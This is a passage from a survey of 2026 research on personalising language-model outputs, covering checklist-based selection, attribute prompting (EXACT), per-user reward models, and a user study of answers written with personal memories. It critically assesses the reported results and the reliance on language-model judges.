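Seo and Lee used P-Check to choose the best of ten answers to each BESPOKE question. They compared the chosen answers with reference answers prepared by human annotators, using word overlap and BESPOKE's automatic evaluator. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, P-Check raised the evaluator's score from 51.6 to 59.8, while VPL raised it to only 52.2. Training the policy with DPO on P-Check's preferences raised the score to 61.2.

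They also showed the policy the checklist and asked it to revise its first answer. One revision raised the evaluator's score to about 59, nearly as much as choosing from ten answers did. For a team that can infer good criteria, putting them in the prompt may therefore be a low-compute alternative to using them in a reward model.

EXACT takes this approach and needs no reward model at all. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, start with 42 attributes, such as "formal", "concise" and "empathetic". For each of the user's past pairs, they look for the set of three attributes $A$ that maximises

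$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x, A) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x, A),$$

the policy's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one when the attributes appear in the prompt. They add one attribute at a time, always taking the one that helps most, which avoids testing every combination. When the user asks something new, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and adds its three attributes to the new one, so the style can vary with the request.

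With policies of 7 to 9 billion parameters, EXACT predicted about 66% of PRISM choices. Putting the user's whole history in the prompt gave 55% to 59%, and training a separate reward model for each user gave 50% to 59%. Each separate model had only about 16 pairs to train on, so their lower accuracy is weak evidence against designs such as LoRe that share data between users.

The reported precision is also hard to believe. Each run tested ten PRISM users with about four pairs each, so chance alone should make the averages vary by about 7 points between runs. The paper describes each run as using a new sample of users, but it reports standard deviations of 1 point or less.

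Gemini-3-Flash used each user's past choices to pick the better of two generated summaries. Against the ordinary policy, EXACT won 72% to 78% of comparisons and the separate reward models won 64% to 71%. With the Qwen policy, their win rates differed by less than a percentage point. The test covered ten users with 15 prompts each, and the judge saw the same history that EXACT used to choose its attributes.

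### What people chose with stronger models

Most of these experiments use policies far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *PrefReward*, published in July 2026, still uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for some of its main tests. If in-context learning keeps improving as policies get larger, as it did in Rezk and colleagues' experiments, these studies may underestimate how well it works.

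*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used stronger models and had the users themselves judge the answers. Its 87 participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared answers written with and without personal memories in the prompt. These memories included facts about the participants, their preferences and recent events.

| Instructions or model | Preferred the answer with memories (%) | Preferred the answer without (%) | About the same (%) |
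|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.2, where relevant | 44.1 | 34.9 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, where relevant | 48.1 | 36.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where relevant | 30.7 | 59.5 | 9.8 |

Personal information in the prompt improved results for two of the models and clearly worsened them for the third. The researchers selected questions whose answers changed substantially with memories, so the effects in ordinary use are probably smaller. Memories also differ from examples of a user's choices or writing, which may better show the style the user wants.

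Language-model judges and ready-made reward models favoured the answers with memories much more often than the participants did. The judges may therefore have overstated the gains from P-GenRM and EXACT, since both evaluations used a language model to judge which text suited the user better.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the participants' choices. It compares two answers on about a dozen features, such as how relevant the memories are and whether the answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. The features depend on the user's memories, but their weights are the same for everyone. On pairs where participants had a strong preference, the model predicted 72.8% of choices by people it hadn't trained on, compared with 59.6% for a language-model judge. So one set of weights can serve different users if the model has information about them, and a new user doesn't need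 to supply preference pairs.
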